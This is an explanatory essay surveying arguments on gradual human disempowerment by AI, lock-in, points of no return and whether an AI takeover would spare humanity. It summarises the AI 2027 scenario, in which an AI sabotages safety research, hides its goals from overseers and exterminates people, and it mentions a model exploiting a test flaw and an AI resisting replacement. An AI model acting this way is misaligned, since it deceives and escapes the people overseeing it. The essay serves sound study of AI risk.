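Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less need to tax its citizens, and citizens who pay little tax tend to be less involved in politics. The government can also use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI profits could have similar effects.

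Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then quadruples the country's output but does most of the work, and the government shares out some of the gains. All the figures are invented and adjusted for inflation.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 400 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 380 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 76 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 82 |
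| State payments to households | 0 | 40 |
| Wages after tax, plus state payments | 42 | 54 |

Most people would call this a success. Workers' households are almost 30% better off, even if they own no shares, and after making the payments, the government has 42 left for everything else, up from 26.

But the government's incentives have changed. Before AI, a training scheme that cost 1 and raised everyone's wages by 10% brought in an extra 1.8 in tax and paid for itself. Now it brings in 0.6, so the finance ministry recommends closing it. If a strike wiped out a tenth of all wages, the direct loss of wage tax would once have been 7% of government revenue, but it would now be less than 1%. If AI companies moved a quarter of their profits abroad, the government would lose 19, which is more than the tax on wages ever raised. Ministers therefore have more reason to listen to the companies than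 to workers.

Citizens now get about three-quarters of their income from the state, which before AI depended on them for money. Redistribution protects people when they lose their wages, but it makes them depend on a state that has fewer reasons to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden. If voters also ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more power over what they read and hear. A more direct form of democracy might give people more control over the state, but whatever was influencing the voters would also have more influence over it.

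A loss of influence in one area can speed up losses in others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. The tobacco industry did both for decades, influencing laws and public attitudes to smoking. The AI companies in the example could pay for campaigns against rules that limit automation. They could honestly tell voters that those rules would reduce voters' monthly payments, and the voters might well agree.

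Nobody in this country has had to lie or break a law. Suppose the companies now ask for permission to mine asteroids and send self-copying machines to other stars. The government expects more revenue, and no voter has to give anything up. A few officials might ask who will decide what happens to those stars, but they have no pressing reason to delay the licence.

Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so resource wealth does not have to destroy popular control. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. Saudi Arabia also still needs soldiers and workers, many from abroad, so no oil state shows what would happen if a government needed hardly any people. Democracies do look after pensioners, who don't work and often pay little income tax, because pensioners vote.

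In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supports the overall argument but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks people's real leverage is that they can rebel, strike or not be there to do the work. If he is right, automating the police and the army may matter more than where tax revenue comes from. Our imaginary country might remain responsive to voters for a long time if people still staffed its army.

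### A series of sensible decisions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a similar process in a short passage on the "erosion of control". Most of the paper is about national security, especially how rival states might deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. The passage warns that people could lose control without anyone seizing it, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". An AI starts by writing emails, then takes on whole projects, and eventually manages departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up.

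A manager at a shipping company might check 200 of its AI's decisions every day. She overrules two, and a review finds that her choices turned out no better than the AI's would have. Her checks delay each shipment by three hours, and a competitor has stopped doing such checks. The company gives her another job. That may be the right decision, but it removes someone who might have caught a rare and very damaging mistake. If every company does the same, within a generation there may be nobody left who knows how to run a shipping network.

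Kulveit and colleagues mainly explain why institutions might stop serving people. Hendrycks and colleagues add a reason why people might not take back control even if they wanted to. Society depends so heavily on power grids that it can't simply switch them off, and the same could become true of AI. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to those that hadn't. Hendrycks and colleagues present no data on how dependent society has already become, and companies don't automate every decision as soon as they can. Their argument is most convincing where competitors act quickly and mistakes do little harm.

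### When the damage accumulates

People already worry about most of the harms in these accounts, such as unemployment, manipulation and surveillance. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

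Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the connections between the economy, politics and the military. Feedback can make it worse, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to recover from the next shock, and beyond some threshold even a small shock can bring down the whole system.

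She imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets and set off riots, and people no longer trust each other enough to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

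Everyone would notice this ending, so only the earlier stages resemble an unnoticed loss. Even then, people would know that jobs had gone and that their fridges had been secretly collecting data about them, but they might not see how the problems were combining. Kasirzadeh criticises experts and regulators for dealing with social harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks separately, which leaves gaps where dangers can build up. A privacy regulator may know about the fridges and a labour ministry about the jobs, while no one is responsible for examining their combined effects.

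The mechanism is also different. Society fails in the perfect storm because it has become fragile, whereas in relative disempowerment it can work extremely well, with reliable electricity and rising incomes. People lose control partly because everything runs so smoothly without them. Better security for power grids would help against the perfect storm but do very little about relative disempowerment.

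Critics may point out that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that accumulated shocks would do permanent damage.

### Couldn't owners and voters stay in charge?

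People could stop working and still own the companies that use AI. They could elect the governments that tax those companies, and courts could protect their property. Many retired people already live on investments and pensions without anyone needing their labour. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay by Millidge, describes a world where all of humanity lives this way, as a "rentier class". Millidge grants that such a world is possible but doubts that ownership would be enough to keep people in control.

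The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related objection, which *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes. He expects AI to be widely owned, with plenty of checks and balances. He points out that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit law-abiding people. He sees no good argument that AI systems in different countries and companies would work together against humans.

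Mowshowitz replies that the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends only on competition. Suppose everyone has a powerful AI that obeys its owner. An owner who insists on understanding and approving each decision will lose to one who gives the AI a goal and leaves it alone. So owners will stop supervising their AIs, one after another, until the AIs make the decisions that matter. He also expects many people to set up AI systems that nobody controls.

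Kulveit and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that ownership is enough. Property rights depend on states and courts, which may become less responsive to people. Owners can also lose power when the economy changes quickly. The paper cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The aristocracy is a better example of relative disempowerment than of ruin. Many landowning families kept their houses and lived comfortably for generations while other people took over running the country. Property law protected their comfort better than their influence. They lost that influence to other humans, though, and most people today think the change was for the better.

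Whether owners could do better this time depends a lot on whether their AI systems are honest with them. Shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, yet they receive the profits and can spend them as they like. A shareholder could turn a distant planet into a nature reserve without understanding rockets, as long as she could give the instruction and find out whether it was carried out. Ownership could give her real control if AI systems report truthfully. But if they have learned to maximise her satisfaction, she may be in the same position as Christiano's investors, believing charming advisers about a reserve that doesn't exist.

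Mowshowitz's argument about competition also seems too sweeping. A trading firm that waits a month for human approval will go bankrupt. But if a probe will take forty years to reach its star, a month spent debating its instructions makes almost no difference, unless a rival is racing to the same star. The decisions that matter most for the long-run future may be among the easiest for people to keep making themselves. States could agree that no AI system may settle another star without a public vote, but someone would first have to think of such an agreement, and the states would have to trust each other to keep it.

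Voters are most likely to step in when something is obviously wrong. A government that let people starve while it built data centres would probably lose the next election, if elections still worked. This is a good reason to doubt that peaceful, well-run democracies would slide into absolute disempowerment. It is much less reassuring about a loss of control that nobody notices, because in that case nobody is starving and the government can campaign on a good record.

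If the legal protections hold and AI systems obey their owners, very few people may still end up in control. In the imaginary country above, workers' households could live on state payments while a few hundred shareholders decided what the machines did in space. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate often focuses on this kind of concentration, and they argue that people could also lose power to AI systems. But as long as the systems remain obedient, control by a small group of human owners seems more likely. Most of humanity would then have no say in its long-run future, and how much of that future was lost would depend on what the owners wanted.

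## When does the loss become irreversible?

If a few hundred shareholders end up deciding what machines do in space, voters might still be able to take that power back by passing a law. At some point they no longer could, and that point may come long before anything that looks like a takeover.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes this argument with career planning in mind. Someone who plans to spend six years on a doctorate before working on AI risk needs to know when that work will stop being useful. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He gives three examples.

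In the first scenario, a developer has a superhuman AI in a secure system and doesn't know how to give it the right aims. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. People could resist a misaligned AI only by using another misaligned AI. They have already lost at this point, though the AI may need years to conquer the world.

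In the second example, no superhuman AI exists. Weaker systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than anyone's ability to make them safe. They earn so much money that the political opposition to slowing their development is too strong to overcome. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

In the third example, the AI is even less capable and is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions have used it to make politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously. The people who would have given the warning may also have fallen out with each other or become worse at working out what is true.

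Only the first example seems final. In the other two, the obstacle is political, and a scandal or a recession can change politics quickly. Kokotajlo himself adds that influence may drain away over several years, and that this may already have started.

### Too late for whom?

Readers objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what someone could do about the problem. Suppose a 1 kg ball falls from a tall building, and a net can hold it as long as its momentum is below 20 kg·m/s. Ignoring air resistance, the ball passes that limit after about two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it would take about four seconds. When it becomes too late to catch the ball therefore depends on which net is available.

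With AI, too, the date depends on which actions count. It could be 1837 if we count every missed chance in history, since Charles Babbage described a general-purpose computing engine that year and could have kept the idea to himself. If we count every physically possible action, it will arguably never be too late, because a person could always type the program for a well-meaning superintelligence by chance.

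Kokotajlo's definition partly answers the objection, because it refers to a particular group and to the influence that group has now. It still needs to take account of what people know. A burglar could open a safe by typing the right six digits, but if he doesn't know the code, each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A more careful version of the definition is:

R(t) = the highest chance of preventing the loss that any plan in A(t) offers

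Here A(t) is the set of plans that a named group could carry out from time t, using only what its members know or could find out in time. The group's point of no return is the time after which R(t) stays below some low threshold, such as 1%. This time can differ between groups. An AI company's engineers may pass theirs when their system copies itself to other data centres, while a government that can still cut the power to all those data centres has more time.

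People could also have a high R(t) and never use it. A contented society might have a working off switch for its AI systems and no reason to press it. That society would not have passed its point of no return, but the outcome might already be predictable.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why recovery is impossible by any route. Showing that people depend heavily on AI isn't enough. Neither is describing society at a single moment, since two societies may look alike and have very different chances of recovery.

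### What could make it last for millions of years?

No ruler in history has made their rule impossible to undo. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and argues that it would make far more durable institutions possible. Such an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

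Finnveden and colleagues count a feature of the future as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. They define this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations, so people living at the time needn't know about the lock-in. The contented society with the unused off switch could qualify. They acknowledge that their definition has the drawback of treating a rash, permanent decision the same as a careful one that people remain free to revise.

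A lasting institution first has to preserve its goals. Suppose it stores them digitally in several copies, each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and a machine resets all the copies to the majority reading every January. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% a year. With eleven, it is less than one in a billion a year. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from earthquakes and fires, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

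Even when goals are copied perfectly, it can be unclear what they mean in a new situation. The text of the Bible has survived, but nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either AI systems or simulated people, and starting a fresh copy whenever a difficult question comes up. The copy would first have to learn how the world had changed, and learning might change its values. An institution could give the facts to many copies in different orders and follow the majority. This would remove random changes in values, but not a change caused by a new argument that every copy found convincing. An institution that was worried enough about such arguments could ban philosophy and halt technological progress.

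A permanent regime also needs enforcers who stay loyal. Human rulers die, and their soldiers sometimes change sides. Disloyalty is probably the bigger threat to a regime. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If reliable AI ran the army and the police, people planning a coup would have no soldiers to recruit.

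Developers don't yet know how to make AI this reliable. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find this easier, because it could use AI no more capable than a person and wouldn't have to worry about faster competitors. It could also test its systems constantly and reset them to earlier versions. They worry more about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. They leave aside whether a lasting institution would be possible after misaligned AI took over, so their argument gives much less support to the idea that a hidden AI could make its aims permanent.

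Full surveillance would be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch each of 8 billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. They cite estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. Even at the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion a year after twenty years. An institution that people were happy with could spend much less, because it might only have to stop them from building powerful weapons, setting up a rival institution or leaving for other stars without permission.

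AI could also make agreements permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine two countries whose automated armies must obey a treaty, or "treaty bots" that enforce it for them. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. For example, two countries might divide up the asteroids in 2050 and be unable to change the division in 2090, even if both wanted to, because the bots would still enforce the original treaty.

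For this to work, each country would have to check what the other's AI would do, which nobody can do reliably today. The countries could also build in an override that works only when both agree. The arrangement would still stop either side from cheating, so they would have little reason to leave out the override unless they wanted to bind their own successors.

Finally, a lasting institution must not lose to a rival. The Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. A world government would have no foreign enemies unless it met aliens. But lock-in doesn't require a single ruler. If many groups send out probes in different directions, they may soon be too far apart to agree on anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. Nobody has fought such a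 war, so this is a guess, but if it is right, a careless first division of the stars could become permanent without anyone intending it.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might become permanent gradually, first securing a few decades of stability and then extending this to centuries as it learned more. There might never be a sharp moment of lock-in for anyone to notice. They also argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%. But the stable state could be a good one, and there is no particular reason for the yearly chance to stay fixed.

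Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens intervene. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, where a society could simply stop changing. These judgments are about what is possible and give little indication of how likely anyone is to do it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky acknowledges that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. "AGI and Lock-in", which Riedel co-wrote, is far more thorough, but it gives no example of an institution that has lasted even ten thousand years.

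### When people forget how to manage without AI

People could also be unable to take back control because they no longer know how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that change over time. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

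dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first half of the top equation describes how people learn, at rate α, from the tasks they still do themselves. The second half describes how they forget, at rate β, as they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a little even when they have no skill left. In the second equation, K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate set by γ, and when others around them delegate, at a rate set by δ. The paradox in the title is that better AI can leave people less capable.

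Recovery is slower than loss. For example, with α and β at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, people who delegate everything see their skill fall from 90% to 2% in about 76 time steps. If they then stop using AI completely, they need about 113 steps to get back to 90%. Recovery starts slowly because they have little skill to build on. They gain only 0.15 percentage points per step at 2% skill, and almost nine times as much at 50%.

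Park and colleagues build slow recovery into their model by assuming that learning requires existing skill and multiplying the learning rate by H + ε, although they say that irreversibility "emerges mathematically". A society with good manuals, or with experts in other countries, might have a much higher ε. In their test, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 78 steps to 28.

The paper also claims that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that getting from no skill to half would take about 2,000 steps. Solving its equation with its own settings gives about 92 steps. The model is much better evidence that recovery would be long and unpleasant than that it would be impossible. A more serious obstacle may be that, throughout the recovery, people would have to avoid AI that does the work better than they can while their competitors kept using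 it.

The threshold is less certain than the basic pattern. Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people for 200 steps, with 50 runs for each level of AI ability (K). Average skill stayed above 80% when K was below 0.80, but was 59% at K = 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where the drop was steepest. In the equations alone, full human skill remains stable until K reaches 1. The earlier collapse comes from random variation they added to the simulations. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that needs testing.

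To connect K to real systems, Park and colleagues divide AI scores on four exams and coding tests by expert human scores. GPT-4 already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later. They don't report a general collapse of skill since then. This doesn't refute the model, because its time steps have no fixed length and test scores may exaggerate what AI can do at work.

The evidence that people lose skills is stronger than the evidence that they can't regain them. Students who used GPT-4 freely for four sessions scored 17% lower than others in exams without it. Experienced doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths in unaided colonoscopies after 12 weeks of working with AI. Park and colleagues use each result to set one forgetting rate in their model, so the model's fit to these results can't confirm its threshold or slow recovery. The model also fits school maths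 scores from 15 countries, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that technology caused the scores to decline.

Losing a skill makes the loss of control irreversible only if people would need that skill to regain control. Drivers who can't read a map could learn again in a weekend. But if nobody could judge whether an AI was telling the truth about its own aims, voters might not know that they had lost control.

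### Keeping decisions reversible without a warning

If no warning comes, safeguards have to work when nobody suspects anything. One option is to put an expiry date on any authority people give to AI. A government might let an AI run the power grid for five years, after which the permission would lapse unless parliament renewed it. Anyone worried wouldn't have to prove that something was wrong to get a vote on it.

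Every renewal would take time and money, and companies would invest less if they might lose their licences. The harm to treaties could be greater, because countries that expect an arms limit to lapse may prepare for that in advance. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

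Parliament also needs a real alternative to renewal. If training people to run the grid takes three years and the vote comes three months before the deadline, refusing to renew would cause blackouts. And an AI that expects to be replaced at the deadline, like one that expects to be retrained, has more reason to risk a takeover before then.

Regular practice could be the alternative. Park and colleagues set K at 0.90 and tested rules that require people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. The last column below is a separate illustration that assumes workers get ten times as much done with AI as without it.

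| Share of work without AI | Average skill in the simulation | Output compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16% | 100% |
| 10% | 22% | 91% |
| 20% | 31% | 82% |
| 30% | 42% | 73% |
| 40% | 53% | 64% |

Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than no rule, but it still leaves skill well below 50%, the level they treat as resilient. To pass that level, people would have to work without AI two days a week, which in this illustration would cut their output by more than a third. A company or an army with rivals would find that very hard to accept.

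There may be less demanding ways to preserve human skills. In the study of students, those whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam. A country might also need only a few thousand people who can inspect and replace its AI systems, even if everyone else forgot how. Critics could reply that people would do better to spend the time on new skills. Park and colleagues find some benefit from this in a version of the model with two skills, but the benefit disappears once AI is good at both. A harder problem is that future AI may do work that no human has ever been able to do, so there would be no old skill to preserve.

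A probe already travelling at half the speed of light can't be called back when the decision to send it expires. People could instead postpone such decisions by agreeing that nobody may claim or settle another star until some later date. Waiting a few decades would barely reduce the number of galaxies we could reach. Waiting to use resources within the solar system could mean giving up more, because asteroids and solar power in space may soon be valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country that took these resources first could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. States could issue temporary mining leases instead of permanent titles, though companies would then have less reason to build anything that lasts.

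A moratorium might fail if even one country or company secretly launched a probe. Preventing that would require close monitoring of everyone who could build one. Finnveden and colleagues list control over who leaves for space among the powers that could keep an institution dominant forever, so the body enforcing the moratorium could become the permanent ruler that the moratorium was meant to prevent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, but somebody would have to make sure those votes still counted.

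States would also have to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, including ones to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A country with probes ready to launch would have much less reason to agree to wait.

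## How does it differ from a sudden takeover, and would people survive it?

An agreement to leave the stars alone for a few decades would not help if AI systems killed everyone before it expired. Many people who worry about AI expect this. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes month by month how it might happen. In its "race" ending, people lose control of AI around the end of 2027, then grow richer and healthier for two and a half years before AI systems kill them.

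### Two and a half good years

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems do most of its research. In September 2027, tests show that copies of its newest system, Agent-4, get better at some safety research when random noise disrupts their thinking, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Tools that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. In October, someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders demand a pause.

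A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence against it is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and by December Agent-5 is advising the most powerful people in the government. The economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. The scenario describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

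A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, and nobody listens. In 2028 it manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it. People mock AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal and merge into a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' aims instead of human ones. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and "to most humans, it looks like alignment was solved".

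By early 2030, robot factories have filled the special zones governments gave them and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons that infect almost everyone without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

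The AI takes over gradually and only the killing is sudden. As a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out, the AI hardly needed to kill people to take over. If Consensus-1 had not wanted the land, the people of 2029 could have gone on enjoying themselves without noticing what they had lost.

| | Race ending of AI 2027 | Unnoticed loss |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | A scandal, then a boom, then mass death | Ordinary life, possibly much improved |
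| Who survives | Nobody, though the AI keeps brain scans | Everyone at first, and perhaps their descendants |
| Time to respond | About three months after the leak, and a few hours at most once the killing starts | Possibly decades before the point of no return, but no obvious reason to use them |
| Chance of a warning shot | High: the leaked memo works as one, and the committee carries on anyway | Low: people may see small failures and fix each one separately |
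| Political reaction | Subpoenas and calls for a pause, which lose force as life improves | Little or none, because voters have few complaints |
| Chance to learn from mistakes | Some until the end of 2027, none afterwards | People learn from the mistakes they can see, which don't include the one that matters |
| What is finally lost | Every human life and the long-run future | Nearly all of the long-run future, though people may keep Earth |

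If an AI tried to take distant galaxies in secret and failed, people might mistake the attempt for a software fault in a space programme, whereas a failed attack on people would at least alert the survivors.

Space could look much the same after either outcome. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an imagined night sky ten thousand years from now. Machines have enclosed every star within ten thousand light-years to harvest its energy, and nothing anywhere is happy about it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness at all is well under 50%, though they admit the number is made up. If they are right about the stars, the main difference between the two outcomes is whether one inhabited planet remains.

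### The price of sparing Earth

Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that people would probably survive. If we discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, Nesov reasons, we probably wouldn't let it die out when saving it was safe and took almost no resources. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers have some success in giving them decent values, so he thinks they could plausibly end up with at least that much concern for us.

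People treat farm animals badly because they profit from a process that causes suffering. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human bodies or human work, so it would have no reason to run such a process. Nesov therefore expects people to live about as well as anyone could on a very small share of the available resources. His rough guess is a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a large part of the cosmic endowment, and a 1% chance of something that people would reject if they thought it through. That leaves a more than 75% chance of a permanent but tolerable loss of power.

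The usual way to show how little this would cost an AI is to work out how much sunlight Earth uses. Earth has a radius *R* of 6.4 × 10^6 metres and is *d* = 1.5 × 10^11 metres from the Sun. It blocks a disc of area π*R*², while at that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is the size of the gap that an AI would have to leave in its swarm of solar collectors.

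This calculation assumes that the gap follows Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't move out of the way, the AI would have to leave a whole ring open. The ring would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about one part in 23,000, which is almost a hundred thousand times as much as the moving gap but still a small fraction.

An AI that keeps people alive may lose more from the delay than from the light it gives up. An AI in a hurry would cover Earth with factories, and it would have to go more slowly to keep people alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that this would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Nesov says that every few years of delay put one more galaxy permanently out of reach. At three years per galaxy, a one-year delay would lose the AI a third of a galaxy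 out of about 4 billion, which is less than one part in ten billion.

### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky thinks these sums prove very little. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares Earth's sunlight to a gift from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault had $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is about $77. He could easily afford to send you that much, but he has no wish to. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that doesn't care about people will likewise not give up even a tiny amount of energy for them.

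Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people could trade for their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, trading hot dogs for buns saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the other country five hours in 50. But this result depends on both countries continuing to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to glue factories because that work was worth less than the hay they ate. An AI would gain from leaving people their sunlight only if they could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make with the same light.

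The argument also depends on an AI that wants all of the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such systems because persistent AI is more useful and sells better. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether its o1 model could break into a computer, but the target computer failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test equipment, started a new copy of the target, and made that copy print the secret the model was supposed to steal. This was impressively persistent, but it is far from wanting all of a star's energy. Yudkowsky's better point may be that if one AI is content with a little energy, somebody will build another that wants more.

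*On Eating the Sun* (2025) suggests that keeping people alive could take an AI more resources than just leaving a gap in its solar collectors for sunlight to reach Earth. The Sun contains most of the matter within four light-years of Earth, and an AI might want to turn that matter into computers. If it took the Sun apart, there would be no sunlight to let through, and the AI would have to light and heat Earth some other way.

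Readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or nearly 0.1% of his wealth. One of them added that people would be asking an AI to let them keep something they already had, not to give them a present. A defender of the post replied that rich people give money to causes they care about, which doesn't help anyone outside those causes.

That reply is correct, and Nesov doesn't dispute it. He says that his argument fails unless AI systems care about people at least slightly, and that how little it would take to keep them alive "only helps up to a point". Yudkowsky is attacking a cruder claim, that AI will leave us alone just because space is big. They disagree about whether AI will care about people at all, and there is hardly any evidence to settle this. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a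 small motive to keep people alive. A commenter on his post who shares many of his intuitions puts it at no more than 10–15%.

### A share or a fixed amount

An AI that cares a little about people might still kill everyone. A comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares it to a shopper who thinks a peach is worth $5 and an apple 5 cents. The shopper spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples, and the AI might likewise use none of its resources to keep people alive.

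Suppose an AI would lose about 33 billion stars, a third of a galaxy, by sparing Earth. If it values humanity as much as a million stars, it will clear the planet because it gains far more than it loses. But if it sets aside a millionth of everything it owns for people, it can spare them and stay well within that share. Both AIs could truthfully say that they care about us, but the difference between these two kinds of caring matters more the richer the AIs expect to become.

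Greenblatt has the second kind in mind. He thinks many people would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even people who usually judge actions by adding up benefits. They respect the wishes of those who already live there, rather than treating them as one of many possible uses of the land. Another reader replies that this may be a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Even if such respect is common among humans, Greenblatt could be wrong about AI, since humans are his only example.

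### Competition between AI systems

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), by Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes mostly optimistic assumptions: AI improves smoothly, the early systems are fairly nice, defences stop any system that tries to grow out of control, and Earth becomes a protected zone. But nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right aims, and no single authority is in charge. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years. He says he isn't very confident in this and doesn't believe the optimistic assumptions.

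His reasoning is evolutionary, much like Bostrom's about the hobbyists who fall behind. At least a few AI systems will try to take as much as they can, and their descendants will inherit this tendency. For a few years there is plenty for everyone, but once someone has claimed all the matter in the solar system, a group that protects slow and useless neighbours is at a disadvantage. AI systems think so fast that a single year could bring them thousands of years' worth of change.

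Raemon describes playing *Factorio*, a computer game in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an alien planet. He tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but then he needed oil, and the only oil he could find at first was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found some elsewhere, though it took him a lot of time, and he noticed how tempting it was to clear out the creatures instead, a temptation that American settlers who wanted land mostly gave in to.

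The evolutionary argument depends heavily on how much it costs to be kind. Suppose two groups of AI systems start out equal, and one spends a share *s* of its income on protecting people while the other reinvests everything. By the time the selfish group has doubled in size *n* times, it is larger by a factor of

2^(*sn*)

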